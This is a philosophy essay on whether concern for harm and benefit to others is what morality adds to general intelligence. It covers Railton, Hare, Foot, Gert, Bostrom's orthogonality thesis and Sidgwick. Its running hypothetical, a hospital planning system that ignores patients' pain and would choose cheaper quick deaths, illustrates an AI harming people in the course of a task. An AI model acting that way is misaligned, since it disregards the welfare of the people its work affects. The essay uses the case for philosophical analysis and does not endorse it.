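# Impartial concern for harm and benefit to others: what morality adds to general intelligence

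## The claim and what it does not say

The moral point of view is the standpoint from which a judgement counts as moral, whichever moral theory the person judging holds. Philosophers have long asked how it differs from other equally careful and fair-minded standpoints, such as that of science. One answer is that someone who judges morally treats harms and benefits to others, and how these are distributed, as mattering in themselves. If that is right, morality requires something beyond general intelligence, the ability to learn and solve problems across an open-ended range of situations.

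### A hospital run for cost

Suppose a hospital hands its planning over to a computer system. For each way of using the beds, staff, drugs and operating theatres, the system always correctly predicts which patients will recover, which will die and how much pain each will be in. It then chooses the cheapest plan.

Much of what the system does will look like care. It will spend heavily on sterile instruments, because an infected wound keeps a patient in bed for an extra week and that costs money. But suppose a woman with a worn-out hip could wait two years for her operation at no cost to the hospital. The system predicts her pain down to the hour, but the pain doesn't affect its plan because it costs the hospital nothing. Worse, a patient who dies quickly may be cheaper than one who lives for decades with a chronic illness, and in that case the system will choose the quick death unless a fine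 or a lawsuit would make it more expensive.

The forecasts are already perfect, so the fault lies in the goal, which counts patients only as an expense. Suppose the hospital's engineers rewrite the goal so that a plan scores points for each patient's welfare and loses points for cost. A patient's welfare is how well or badly their life goes for them. Harm is whatever lowers welfare, and benefit is whatever raises it. The woman's pain now counts against leaving her on the waiting list, even though it costs the hospital no more than before.

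The rewritten system still ignores how benefits are distributed. Suppose there are ten equally ill patients and two plans with the same price. An even plan gives each patient one more year of good health. A lopsided plan gives one patient ten more years and the other nine nothing. Both plans add ten years in total, so the system has no reason to choose one over the other, though many people would think there is one. The engineers can supply a reason by making each further year for the same patient count for less than the year before. If a patient's score is the square root of the years gained, for instance, the even plan scores 10 and the lopsided plan about 3.2. The square root is only one possible rule, and economists and philosophers defend several rival rules for ranking distributions. The forecasts have stayed the same from the cost-cutting system to the final one, and the engineers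 have changed only how the system uses them.

### Six criteria, five of them shared with science

The philosopher Peter Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, wanted a way to recognise moral thinking without first settling which moral theory is true. His model was science. Supporters of rival scientific theories still share a scientific point of view, with common standards for what counts as a good reason, and that is why they can disagree instead of talking past each other. Railton proposed that people with rival moral theories share a moral point of view in the same way. He gave six criteria for it:

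1. It is impartial, and so does not favour one person's or one sect's perspective or interests.
2. It is general, and deals in reasons that reach beyond the single case.
3. It is consistent, or more loosely coherent: like cases get like treatment.
4. It is independent of special authority. The grounds for a view are ones that other people could in principle share.
5. It guides thought and action. People who argue over an answer take it to bear on what to believe or do.
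6. It has a non-instrumental concern with "the harm or benefit of those actually or potentially affected".

Railton finds the first five in science too. A chemist's result should not depend on who paid for the experiment, and it should hold for other samples of the same compound. A famous professor's say-so does not establish it. Chemists also argue over results because they expect to rely on them. Railton applied the point about authority to morals in a later interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020). He argued that an all-powerful and all-knowing being's commands would not be moral just because of its power and knowledge, since such a being could have immoral values. One would need an idea of goodness that did not come from that being to call its commands good.

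The cost-cutting hospital system meets the five shared criteria and fails only the sixth. It favours no patient, applies one rule to every ward, and treats two patients with the same costs in the same way. It does not defer to senior surgeons, and anyone with the data could check its calculations. Its output determines what the hospital does.

This is a reason not to use "moral point of view" and "impartial point of view" interchangeably, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says writers sometimes do. The hospital system is impartial in the sense that it neglects everybody equally. It would still count as impartial under a richer definition, giving equal weight to everyone affected, which Railton used in the Future of Life Institute interview, because it gives everyone a weight of zero. To exclude the hospital system, a defender of the usage has to add that the weight must be above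 zero, which restates the sixth criterion.

Railton grants that scientists care about harm, and a toxicologist may spend a whole career measuring it. His point is about what counts as a reason for a conclusion. If a widely used pesticide turned out to damage children's nerves, that would be terrible, but how terrible it would be is not evidence for or against the finding. When the question is whether to keep spraying, the damage is itself a reason to stop. The harm a mistake would do does seem relevant to how much evidence the toxicologist should require before declaring the pesticide safe, and a critic could raise this as an objection. But declaring a product safe is an action that can hurt people if it is mistaken, so it is already partly a moral matter.

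Railton offered concern with harm and benefit as one example of how morality differs from science, not as the only difference. In the Future of Life Institute interview he also named other features of moral thought, including reciprocity and treating people as ends rather than mere means, which play no obvious part in evaluating a chemical hypothesis. He did not offer the six criteria as a definition of morality, which he thought unnecessary for studying how people learn it. Others would dispute even this modest claim. Bloomfield (2019) warns in *Moral Point of View* that a generally agreed sense of the phrase will be hard to find. Some philosophers require only that a set of principles has final authority in a person's life, and by that standard a ruthless egoist can have a moral point of view. Others add a condition on content, most often that the person takes effects on others into account.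 Railton's sixth criterion places him in the second group.

### Concern for its own sake

Non-instrumental concern gives weight to something for its own sake and not as a means to a further goal. The hospital's spending on sterile instruments is instrumental, because the cost-cutting system would stop preventing infections if they stopped costing money.

In people the further goal can be harder to spot, because it may be their own peace of mind. Someone distressed by a child's crying may comfort the child only to end their own distress, and closing the window could achieve the same goal. Railton accepts that if all sympathy aimed only at relieving one's own distress, it would be self-centred and would not meet the sixth criterion. He attributes a psychological theory of this kind to Immanuel Kant, who denied that sympathy had moral relevance. People do feel satisfaction when they relieve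 a stranger's suffering, but David Hume argued that they feel it only because they already wanted to relieve the suffering. The satisfaction would then be a result of their concern and could not be its purpose.

Concern in this sense does not need warm feeling. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, argues that an artificial system would not need to relive anyone's experience. It would need to model others' inner states well enough from their behaviour and give intrinsic weight to their goals when comparing courses of action. He draws an analogy with translation, where a program that has never felt nostalgia might still render the French "neiges d'antan" as "snows of yesteryear" rather than the clumsy "snows of previous years". A system can also model others well without giving their goals intrinsic weight. In the hospital example, the cost-cutting version models every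 patient's condition perfectly but uses that model only to calculate the bill.

A moral patient is a being whose harms and benefits count morally for its own sake. Railton's criterion includes everyone potentially affected, so it covers the people in the hospital's beds, those the hospital turned away, and those who might catch an infection there next winter. It does not settle which kinds of being can be harmed. In *Peter Railton’s Uehiro Lectures 2022*, Kiener reports a dispute about this from Railton's lectures in Oxford. Several audience members, including the philosopher Jeff McMahan, objected that an interest is something whose satisfaction increases well-being, and that AI systems have no well-being. Railton conceded that artificial interests differ from human ones but insisted that they are genuine, because events can advance the objectives defined by a system's reward function, its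 built-in measure of success.

The hospital system has no interests by McMahan's test, because it is no better off when it achieves its objective of low cost. It does have interests under Railton's less demanding notion, but that leaves it unclear why frustrating them would be a harm in the sense relevant to the sixth criterion.

### Why this is not utilitarianism

Railton's criterion requires only that harm and benefit bear directly on moral judgement, so a theory can meet it without being utilitarian. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare, counting everyone's welfare equally, and some hold that impartial concern with harm and benefit is the entire basis of morality. Railton argues that the other major traditions also meet his criterion. Deontological theories start from duties, which can forbid an act even when it would produce more total welfare.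 These duties typically include not harming people and helping those in need. Virtue theories ask what a person of good character would do. They typically connect virtue with human flourishing and count generosity and beneficence among the central virtues. Railton does not discuss contractualists here, who look for principles that people would agree to under suitable conditions, but how a principle would affect the people living under it is an obvious ground for accepting or refusing it.

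Suppose the hospital has promised its last free bed to one patient, and a second patient arrives who would gain slightly more from it. A utilitarian adds up the gains and losses on each side, including any damage a broken promise does to people's trust in the hospital. The British moral philosopher W. D. Ross held that people have several basic duties, which can conflict, and that there is no strict rule for which is weightier. Railton thinks Ross's theory may be the closest to common sense in contemporary Western society. On a view like Ross's, the promise is a reason to give the bed to the first patient, the newcomer's need is a reason to give it to the second, and the hospital has to use its judgement. The utilitarian and Ross may well give the bed to different people, but both treat the newcomer's loss as relevant.

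So many theories can meet this criterion that it cannot demand much. A system that valued a patient's life at one penny, for the patient's own sake, would give harm direct relevance and still be monstrous. The six criteria do not specify how much weight harm should have against cost, promises or rights, because that depends on the particular moral theory.

### The clause about distribution

Railton's 2017 wording covers harm and benefit but not how they are distributed among people. He restates the criterion twice later in the article without mentioning distribution, although some of the research he cites is about infants who notice whether other people get fair shares. The abstract of his Oxford lectures, on the University of Oxford's *2022 Lectures* page, lists distributive justice among the long-recognised moral questions that AI may raise in an acute form. That makes it a topic for moral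 judgement rather than a mark of the moral point of view. The clause about distribution is therefore best taken as an extension of Railton's claim, and it needs its own defence.

The even and lopsided plans give the clause some support, since a system can care about every patient and still have no preference between the plans. But a strong version of the clause, on which the moral point of view requires everyone to value an even spread for its own sake, would be too demanding. A utilitarian who cares only about the total values an even spread only when it raises the total, for instance because a year of health does more good to someone who has had few. The strong version would imply that this utilitarian has no moral view at all, rather than a mistaken one. Few people would accept that, and the criteria would lose the neutrality between theories that Railton wanted from them.

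A weaker version of the claim is easier to defend. It requires a moral judge to treat who gets what as a question that needs a justified answer. Almost any plan for a hospital helps some patients at the expense of others, so anyone who cares about all of them needs a way to weigh one person's loss against another's gain. One candidate is the utilitarian answer, which is to add up the gains and losses and count only the total.

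### Two readings of "beyond general intelligence"

The claim that this concern is something beyond general intelligence can mean two things. On a conceptual reading, the idea of intelligence does not include the concern, so one could completely describe what makes an agent good at learning and solving problems without mentioning that it cares about harm to others. On a factual reading, a highly intelligent agent can actually lack the concern.

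The conceptual reading can be true while the factual one is false. "Has a heart" and "has kidneys" mean different things, and nobody could infer one from the other by thinking about the words. Yet every healthy vertebrate with a heart has kidneys, because of how such bodies develop and what keeps them alive. Concern for others might similarly accompany high intelligence. Railton, who describes general intelligence as a capacity for open-ended problem-solving, suspects that the two develop together and that removing the concern would damage the intelligence.

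The factual reading does imply the conceptual one. A single clear case of a highly intelligent agent with no concern for others would establish both, because the concept of intelligence cannot include such concern if a genuinely intelligent agent can lack it.

The hospital system predicts perfectly, but it does only one job. It does not have to win a colleague's trust, learn a language from other speakers or keep a research group together, so it is not such a case. The example shows that knowing about harm is different from giving weight to it, and that a narrow system can do the first without the second. Whether the same is possible for an agent that had to cope with everything people cope with depends on what that agent would have to learn, and from whom.

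## Conceptual analysis: whether concern for others is part of what "moral" means

A hospital manager might sincerely believe that every hospital ought to choose the cheapest plan, whatever happens to the patients, including any hospital where she might be a patient herself. Philosophers disagree about whether her guiding principle is a terrible moral principle or not a moral principle at all.

Whether philosophers treat concern for others as part of what "moral" means depends on how they define morality. A formal definition identifies a moral principle by the way someone holds it, for instance by whether she acts on it and applies it to everyone alike. A material definition adds a condition on subject matter. Wong, in *Morality, Definition of*, treats benefit and harm as material conditions. His formal features include overridingness, which means that moral principles take priority over a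 person's other aims when they conflict. The American philosopher William Frankena described this division in a series of papers. As *Morality and Self-Government* (1981) recounts, he distinguished philosophers who think formal conditions are enough from those who also require a "material" and "social" condition.

If the formal camp is right, someone can take the moral point of view without caring about anybody. Railton's sixth criterion would then describe a decent morality rather than morality in general.

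### Hare's two formal conditions

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare gave the best-known formal account in *The Language of Morals* (1952) and *Freedom and Reason* (1963). He thought that moral judgements are prescriptive and universalizable, and he defined both conditions without reference to harm. Because moral judgements are prescriptive, someone who sincerely accepts "I ought to repay this money" accepts an instruction to repay it and will do so if she can. Universalizability means that whoever makes a moral judgement must make the same judgement about every situation with the same general features, no matter who is in which role. "Everyone ought to do what is in my interest" fails this test because it refers to one particular person.

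Hare's account of "ought" still gives a victim a way to argue against being harmed. In one of his examples, a creditor wants to send his debtor to prison, which the law allows. But the creditor owes money to a third man, who could do the same to him. If he judges that he ought to imprison his debtor, he must also judge that the third man ought to imprison him, and he must be willing for that to happen. Few people would be, so he will probably drop the judgement. If there were no third man, he would have to imagine one. The argument depends on the creditor's own aversion to prison, because the meaning of "ought" requires only that his judgements be consistent.

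### The man who clasps his hands

Philippa Foot thought that formal conditions count too many principles as moral. In *Moral Arguments* (1958), she imagined people who insist that nobody should run round trees left-handed or look at hedgehogs by moonlight. They obey these rules, apply them to everyone and urge others to follow them, yet admit that the rules are completely pointless. On a purely formal account, the ban on looking at hedgehogs could be a basic moral principle, which Foot found hard to accept.

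Her more famous example comes from *Moral Beliefs*, a paper from the following year. A man thinks he has a duty to clasp his hands three times in an hour, and he praises others who do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), she held that this could be a moral judgement only against a special background that connected the clasping with human good or harm. She compared it with pride, since nobody can intelligibly be proud of laying one hand on the other three times in an hour, unless perhaps a stroke has made the movement difficult and it is a step towards recovery.

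The example is good evidence that a rule needs a point to be moral, and that fervour and consistency are not enough. It is weaker evidence that the point must be the good of other people, because the stroke patient's achievement is good for the patient.

Foot supported the conclusion with an analogy to rudeness. Behaviour is rude, roughly, when it causes offence by showing a lack of respect. Someone who grants that an act did this cannot deny that it was rude. Someone who calls it "rude" to walk slowly up to a front door, without thinking that this offends anyone, is misusing the word. He may refuse to discuss rudeness, but if he does discuss it, he cannot decide for himself what counts as evidence of it. Foot thought that the evidence for applying a moral word is fixed in the same way. The analogy proves that a word of praise or blame can have its evidence fixed in this way, but not that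 moral words do, or that their evidence concerns harm and benefit. Foot thought the link to harm and benefit was undeniable, though she said that its exact form needed patient investigation.

A defender of the formal view can reply that the hand-clasper does have a morality, though a very strange one. Singer (1973), in *The Triviality of the Debate Over "Is-Ought" and the Definition of "Moral"*, describes an even more permissive position, which he calls neutralism. Under neutralism, a person's morality is whatever principle she lets override all her others, and clasping one's hands could qualify. Ordinary speech gives this some support, since people do say of a devoted painter that art was his morality. But that sounds like a figure of speech, and it would be less striking if "morality" simply meant "top priority".

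Hare's sharper objection was that a material definition settles the question by decree. He was criticizing G. J. Warnock, another Oxford philosopher. Midgley recounts in *Is 'Moral' a Dirty Word?* that Warnock listed four possible marks of a moral view: the feelings that surround it, its importance in a person's life, its universalizability, and its topic, which is human happiness, interests, needs or wants. He thought the topic was the most central and explained the others. In his view, people feel awe towards a principle, live by it and demand it of others because they believe that it deeply affects human happiness. Without that belief, the same awe and insistence might only be signs of compulsion or taboo.

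Hare replied in a 1968 review that Warnock's position would preserve morality only for people to ignore it. Anyone who disagreed would be told that they could not be making a moral judgement. People who still cared about how to live would be unmoved, and would say that they didn't believe in making moral judgements.

Foot had already replied to this sort of charge in *Moral Arguments*. She argued that the charge assumes the pointless rules are moral rules, which is the point in dispute. Nobody calls it prejudice to deny that a rule one man invents for himself is etiquette. To guard against parochialism, she added that her criteria would be wrong if they excluded Friedrich Nietzsche. Nietzsche said that he wanted to increase suffering, but he defended this by appeal to strength and individuality, and people can see why someone might think those good. Frankena (1973), in *Under What Net?*,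 agreed with Foot that the purely formal position is indefensible.

### The fanatic

Hare's own *Freedom and Reason* contains a case that looks even more damaging to his view. A Nazi believes that Jews ought to die, and Hare asks him to imagine discovering that he is Jewish. Most people with such views would try to avoid the conclusion that they ought to die, but a true fanatic answers that he and his family ought to die too. He has applied his principle to everyone and accepts what it requires of him, so it meets both of Hare's conditions. Hare took comfort in thinking that such people are rare.

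The fanatic shows that someone can universalize a principle without any concern for its victims. But he supports Foot's argument less well than the hand-clasper does. Nazis claimed that Jews were harming the German nation. The claim was false and wicked, but it was about harm and benefit, so a fanatic who relies on it could have a moral view by Foot's test as well as by Hare's. Foot's condition doesn't require the impartial concern that he lacks.

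Hare later tried to derive impartial concern from the formal conditions alone. In *Moral Thinking* (1981) he argued that someone who fully grasps another person's suffering, including how much that person wants it to stop, will acquire an equally strong wish not to suffer like that if he were in the other's place. Since a universal prescription applies to everyone's position, he must weigh all these wishes together as if they were his own, which leads to a kind of utilitarianism. The fanatic must then put his victims' wishes ahead of his ideal, unless his devotion to it is stronger than all their wishes combined.

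If this argument worked, a material definition would be unnecessary, because anyone who used "ought" correctly and knew enough would end up giving weight to everyone. The argument is weakest where it moves from knowing what someone wants to wanting something oneself. The hospital system predicts each patient's pain to the hour without coming to want to prevent it. Hare would have to say that it doesn't really know what the pain is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* says posterity is unlikely to accept his theory as logically valid.

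### Baier, Gert and a town of egoists

Kurt Baier's 1958 book *The Moral Point of View* made its title phrase famous. He held that moral rules must be for "the good of everyone alike". One of his tests is whether a person could accept a rule at the receiving end as well as at the giving end. A rule that lets landowners flog their servants fails, because a landowner would not accept it if he were a servant. The test resembles Hare's reversal of roles, but Baier's view rejects the fanatic's principle even if the fanatic is willing to die under it, because killing him would do him no good.

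Baier's condition that moral rules must be for the good of everyone alike excludes many historical codes. A slaveholding society's rules did not meet it, so by this condition that society had no morality. It seems more natural to say that it had a bad one. The condition works better as an account of what a morality should be like than as a test of whether a code is a morality.

Bernard Gert, an American philosopher, set out a more modest goal and a more detailed structure. He called morality a public system, which means that everyone it applies to can know its rules and that it is not irrational for any of them to follow those rules. Morality is also informal, because no judge or procedure settles every moral dispute, just as a basketball game in the park has no referee whose decisions are final. But people can't quit morality by losing interest, as they can quit a game.

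The goal of this system is to lessen harm. Gert counted five basic harms: death, pain, disability, loss of freedom and loss of pleasure. Five of his ten moral rules forbid causing them. The other five tell people not to deceive, to keep promises, not to cheat, to obey the law and to do their duty, because much more harm would follow if people could not trust one another in these ways. The rules have exceptions, and someone considering breaking a rule should ask what would happen if everyone knew that they could break it in the same circumstances. Running a red light at an empty junction may hurt nobody, but there would be more accidents if everyone knew it was allowed. Helping others is morally good in Gert's system, but declining to help is not immoral.

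Foot and Gert make harm part of the content of a moral code, which doesn't require the people who hold the code to be concerned for others. Suppose everyone in a town supports a ban on killing, but only because each person fears being killed. The ban is public and lessens harm, even though nobody in the town has any non-instrumental concern for anyone else. Gert's account allows for this because rational people only have to be willing to advocate the code, and someone can advocate a code to others without planning to follow it.

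Frankena's definition does exclude the town. In the 1973 edition of his textbook *Ethics*, he required that whenever a person's actions affect others, her own reasons include facts about what those actions do to the lives of other sentient beings as such. He mentioned both the promotion and the distribution of good and evil, so his definition is very close to Railton's sixth criterion with a clause on distribution added. It also requires more than Foot's examples can establish, because they show only that a moral rule needs a point, and the townspeople's ban on killing has one.

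### What people call moral and what is moral

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality*, an entry that Gert originally wrote, distinguishes two senses of "morality". In the descriptive sense, a morality is a code of conduct that a society, group or individual accepts. A historian uses the word this way when writing about the morality of ancient Sparta. In the normative sense, morality is the code that all rational people would endorse under certain conditions. Someone who says slavery was immoral even where everyone approved of it is using the normative sense.

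In the descriptive sense, the material view is a claim about what people treat as moral, and there is evidence against it. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong points out that many people think flag-burning and cannibalism are morally wrong even when they harm nobody. Survey findings about purity and loyalty support this. Even if these people are mistaken, they are still making moral judgements, so not every moral judgement is about harm.

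It does not refute the weaker claim, made in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that every society's morality includes some concern with harm to at least some people, even if it ranks loyalty or purity higher. But a code centred on loyalty may allow its followers to do terrible things to outsiders, so the concern that all moralities share falls well short of impartial concern.

The flag-burning objection is much weaker in the normative sense, because a defender of the material view can deny that all rational people would endorse a ban. But the normative sense does not establish the material view, because all rational people might also endorse rules of prudence, such as saving for old age, and that would not make the rules moral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that a definition needs some further element, and suggests a kind of impartiality or the function of enabling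 people to live together. Someone on Hare's side could propose universalizability instead, which would restart the original dispute.

The same ambiguity appears in AI research. Vida and colleagues surveyed nearly 100 papers on morality in AI and language processing, and found that it was often unclear whether the papers treated morality purely empirically or also normatively. A developer who trains a model on people's judgments about what is wrong is using "moral" in the descriptive sense. The model learns what those people condemn, but showing that they are right would take a separate argument.

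### Four hard cases

Defenders of a material definition can try to explain away a code that seems to be a counterexample by calling it either non-moral or a mistaken morality. The second reply works only if the code's followers are mistaken about harm and benefit. If harm and benefit play no part in their thinking, defenders who call them morally mistaken concede that a moral view need not involve either.

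Codes of honour usually fall into one of these two groups. Before his duel with Aaron Burr in 1804, the American statesman Alexander Hamilton wrote that his religious and moral principles were strongly opposed to duelling. He fought anyway, and Burr killed him. Hamilton evidently did not think of honour as his morality, even though it decided what he did, which counts against the neutralist idea that a person's overriding principle is always a moral one. He also wrote that if he refused, he would lose the public standing he needed to be useful in later crises. Because this reason appeals to benefit, his decision can also be seen as moral reasoning, though perhaps bad reasoning. Other duellists argued that the practice taught courage and good manners. They had a moral view but were probably wrong about the effects of duelling. Codes of honour are therefore not a serious threat to the material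 view in either the descriptive or the normative sense of "moral".

Divine command is harder to classify. Many believers think that God commands what is good for people, or that they owe God obedience out of gratitude, and both views are clearly connected with benefit. The difficult case is a believer who thinks that gathering wood on the Sabbath is wrong only because God forbids it, and would be wrong even if the ban did nobody any good. Railton would exclude this view both because it doesn't depend on benefit and because it relies on special authority. *On Frankena and Religious Ethics* (1975) objects that Frankena's analysis leaves central parts of Christian ethics outside morality. Frankena's defenders could accept this and add that something outside morality may still matter more than morality. Some religious thinkers have wanted to say this. Søren Kierkegaard, for example, saw God's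 order that Abraham kill his son as a conflict between ethics and faith, not as a new moral duty. But a believer who insists that the Sabbath rule is a moral rule has a counterexample to the claim that concern for others is part of what "moral" means, if the word is used in its descriptive sense. In the normative sense, she would have to show that all rational people would endorse the rule.

Duties to oneself are a counterexample to any definition of "morality", in either sense, on which every moral judgement must concern others. Suppose that a castaway with no hope of rescue lets her mind and talents decay. Kant would say that she is failing in a duty, though no one else is affected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that belief in such duties may be left over from a time when people did not clearly separate morality from religion. This seems too quick, since someone can think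 that the castaway is wasting her life without thinking about God. The entry itself concedes that the restriction to others is controversial and probably should not be part of the definition. Foot's condition allows for duties to oneself because it mentions human good in general, which includes the castaway's own good. Frankena's condition also allows for them, since it requires reasons about other people only when other people are affected.

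Nature that benefits nobody is the hardest of the four cases to explain in terms of harm or benefit. In 1973 the Australian philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last man on Earth destroying every living thing he could reach, painlessly if need be. To remove any question of harm to animals, suppose that only the man is left, and that he blows up a great canyon on his last day because he enjoys explosions. Many people would say that he ought not to do it. Their judgement is about what the man may do, not how the canyon looks, so it is hard to call it aesthetic. Perhaps a forest has a good of its own and can be harmed, but it is difficult to say the same of rock. The judgement may be mistaken, but saying so treats it as a moral judgement, and so gives up the claim that moral judgements must rest on harm or benefit. Appealing to what rational people would endorse doesn't help either, because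 it is unclear whether they would protect the canyon.

Midgley's version of the material view can accommodate the canyon. She thought that the word "moral" mainly marks a certain seriousness and importance, and that morality is linked with human happiness because happiness is overwhelmingly important. If other things are important enough, they can matter morally too. Foot's list of questions that a moral claim must face includes "why is it important?" as well as "what harm does it do?". A hand-clasper with no special background can answer neither question, but the canyon's defender can at least try to answer the first.

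So not every moral judgement is about harm or benefit to others. It is still plausible that a person's whole outlook must include some concern for others to count as moral. Someone who would risk his life to save a canyon but saw no reason to pull a drowning child out of a pond would have an ideal, perhaps a noble one, but most people would think he lacked something that belongs to any moral outlook. That is a judgement about how people use the concept, and a determined formalist can reject it.

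### Whether anything depends on the word

Singer thought that philosophers had wasted a lot of time on this dispute. In his example, Jack wants Bill to give money to famine relief instead of buying a Mercedes. If they define morality by its content, as impartial concern with suffering and happiness, Jack can prove that Bill morally ought to give the money, but Bill can reply that he isn't interested in morality. If they define it as whatever principles Bill treats as overriding, Bill can't be indifferent to morality, but he can say that his moral principles take no account of strangers. Either way, Jack has to appeal to the same things to change Bill's mind, such as sympathy or the emptiness of a selfish life.

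Hare's position, which sets formal conditions on moral principles but leaves their content open, does no better. Bill might hold the ideal that people should support themselves, and sincerely accept that he should starve too if he were poor. He would then have a moral principle, but famine victims could not appeal to it for his help. Or he might be an egoist who declines to universalize anything, and so has no moral principles and doesn't mind lacking them.

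Singer is right that no definition can make Bill care, but the choice of definition can still mislead, and Singer himself warned against switching definitions halfway through an argument. For example, someone might point out that any intelligent agent with coherent aims must have some overriding principles, call these principles its morality, and conclude that the agent must have some concern for suffering. Because the premise uses the neutralist definition and the conclusion uses the material one, this does not show that intelligence brings concern with it, which would require an argument about intelligence itself.

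## Arguments about whether a fully intelligent agent could lack the concern

Suppose engineers improved the hospital's cost-cutting system, which could do only one job, until it could do everything clever people do, such as bargaining with suppliers, writing medical papers and running a research group. Philosophers disagree about whether it could still treat patients purely as an expense. David Hume and Nick Bostrom gave reasons to think it could. Henry Sidgwick and Thomas Nagel hoped to show that good reasoning leads to concern for others. Peter Railton takes a position between these, as he thinks an agent could hardly become so capable without acquiring some concern.

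### Intelligence with almost any goal

Hume, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that reason alone cannot move anyone to act. A woman may work out that the last bus leaves at midnight, but she will go to the stop only if she wants to get home. Hume thought a want, unlike a belief, cannot be true or false, because it doesn't represent anything. A want can depend on a false belief, as when someone wants to eat a mushroom he wrongly thinks is harmless. People can also choose a means that won't get them what they want, but in both cases the mistake is in the belief. Hume concluded that it would not be contrary to reason for him to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger.

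Hume meant that someone could have this preference without reasoning badly. He did not expect to meet anyone like that, because he thought nearly everyone feels some sympathy for others, and he built his moral theory on that sympathy. His view therefore allows that every intelligent person cares about others, as long as something other than reason explains why.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, claims that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. He allows for some exceptions, such as a machine too simple to hold a complicated goal. Bostrom's claim is that a brilliant agent with a trivial or horrible goal is logically possible. He doesn't claim that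 such an agent is likely or would be easy to build.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky defended a similar view in 2013 by describing a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine could presumably work out how many paperclips any action would produce, since that is a factual question. Its builders would then only need to make it perform the action that produces the most. Anyone who thinks this machine is impossible has to explain why a superintelligence could not answer questions about paperclips, or why nobody could make it act on the answers. This is a strong argument that such a mind could exist, but it assumes that the machine is already superintelligent. It leaves open whether a machine could learn everything it needed to know while caring only about paperclips.

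The online essay *The Domain of Orthogonality* objects that many of these combinations would be impossible if moral truths are self-motivating, meaning that anyone who knows one is moved to act on it. If it is a fact that torture is wrong, a superintelligence would presumably discover this and then want to avoid torture. Bostrom replied to this sort of objection that the agent might have another desire strong enough to override this one, or might be superb at planning without ever forming the moral belief. Prediction doesn't require the belief, since an agent can foresee how people will react to torture if it knows that they think torture is wrong.

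A critic could insist that an agent which misses a whole class of truths is not fully intelligent, but this makes moral knowledge part of the definition of full intelligence. A machine that could outwit everyone on Earth would be just as possible and just as dangerous if it didn't meet that definition.

### Sidgwick's two principles

Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, thought that people can know by reason alone that some aims are better than others. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) he held it to be self-evident that one individual's good is no more important than another's "from the point of view of the Universe". He also held that a rational being should aim at what is good in general, not just at a part of it. He concluded that each person ought to give everyone else's good the same weight as their own, which he called the axiom of universal benevolence. If the axiom is true and a fully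 intelligent agent would see that it is, such an agent would at least know that it ought to care.

Sidgwick, however, found egoism just as evident as universal benevolence. Each person is separate from every other, so it seems rational for a woman to care about her own life in a way that she doesn't care about anyone else's. Suppose a surgeon discovers that her error killed a patient. If she reports it, the hospital will prevent similar deaths but she will lose her career. Under universal benevolence she should report it, but under egoism she should keep quiet. A God who rewarded the virtuous would remove the conflict by making honesty in her interest, but Sidgwick did not think ethics could prove that such a God exists. He called the conflict the dualism of practical reason and never resolved it.

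He also saw that one argument against egoism does not work against every egoist. An egoist who says that his happiness is simply good, as part of the universe, has to explain why the same amount of happiness in someone else is less good. But a more careful egoist, who says only that he ought to pursue his own happiness, has made no claim about the universe and does not have to explain this.

### Tomorrow's pain and other people's pain

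Nagel, an American philosopher, tried to give a better argument in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He started from concern for one's own future, which most egoists accept. A man who will be in Rome in six weeks will have a reason to speak Italian when he gets there, so he has a reason to start learning it now, even if he doesn't feel like it. If he denied this, he would be treating the present as the only real time.

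Nagel thought that indifference to others involves a parallel mistake. Suppose a man with gout finds a stranger standing on his toe. He dislikes it, but he also thinks the stranger has a reason to move. If his pain gives the stranger a reason, it must do so because it is pain, not because it is his, so he has to admit that a stranger's pain gives him a reason too. If he refuses, he is treating himself as the only real person. Nagel's argument is meant to work whatever the man with gout wants, unlike Hare's argument about the creditor and the debtor, which also reversed roles but depended on what the creditor happened to want.

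The egoist has a good answer, which is that each person has a reason to relieve his own pain and no reason to relieve anyone else's. This view treats everyone as equally real and holds them all to the same principle. The egoist must stop thinking that strangers have a reason to care about his pain, which would be an odd way to live, but he doesn't contradict himself. Nagel later gave up the claim that any reason one person has must also be a reason for everyone else.

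The British philosopher Derek Parfit challenged egoism in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing it with caring only about the present. An egoist dismisses a stranger's pain because it isn't his, but someone who cares only about the present can similarly dismiss the pain he will feel at eighty because it isn't happening now. The egoist is awkwardly placed if he accepts the first reason and rejects the second. But he could resolve the tension by ceasing to care about his old age as easily as by starting to care about strangers.

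Even if Nagel's original argument succeeded, it would show only that an agent without concern for others was mistaken about its reasons. Some very clever people make the corresponding mistake about their own futures when they smoke or fail to save. Nagel's conclusion would therefore refute Hume but not Bostrom, whose thesis is about which agents are possible, not whether their goals are reasonable.

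### Whether evolution discredits egoism

In 2012 the philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued that evolution could settle Sidgwick's conflict. *Evolution and Impartiality* (Kahane 2014) sets out their argument as follows before attacking it. Because people who favoured themselves and their families left more descendants, natural selection would have made people believe in doing so whether or not there was any good reason to. That the belief seems obvious is therefore no evidence for it. The belief that a stranger's good matters just as much doesn't seem to have helped anyone to reproduce, so de Lazari-Radek and Singer infer that it comes from a general ability to reason. If so, the argument undermines the view that egoism is self-evident without undermining universal benevolence.

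Kahane doubts the biology, because pure egoists would probably have done badly in the small, close-knit groups in which early humans lived. Evolution therefore explains a preference for oneself and one's relatives better than it explains Sidgwick's egoism. But his main objection holds even if the biology is right.

Universal benevolence is the principle that people should treat everyone's good impartially, but it doesn't specify what anyone's good is. It is useful only when combined with a belief about welfare, such as the belief that pain is bad. Few beliefs about value have a more obvious evolutionary explanation, because an animal that enjoyed being injured would leave few descendants. If an evolutionary origin discredits the belief in favouring one's family, it also discredits the belief that pain is bad. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could then justifiably claim that whatever is good for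 people should count equally for everyone, but not that anything is good for people.

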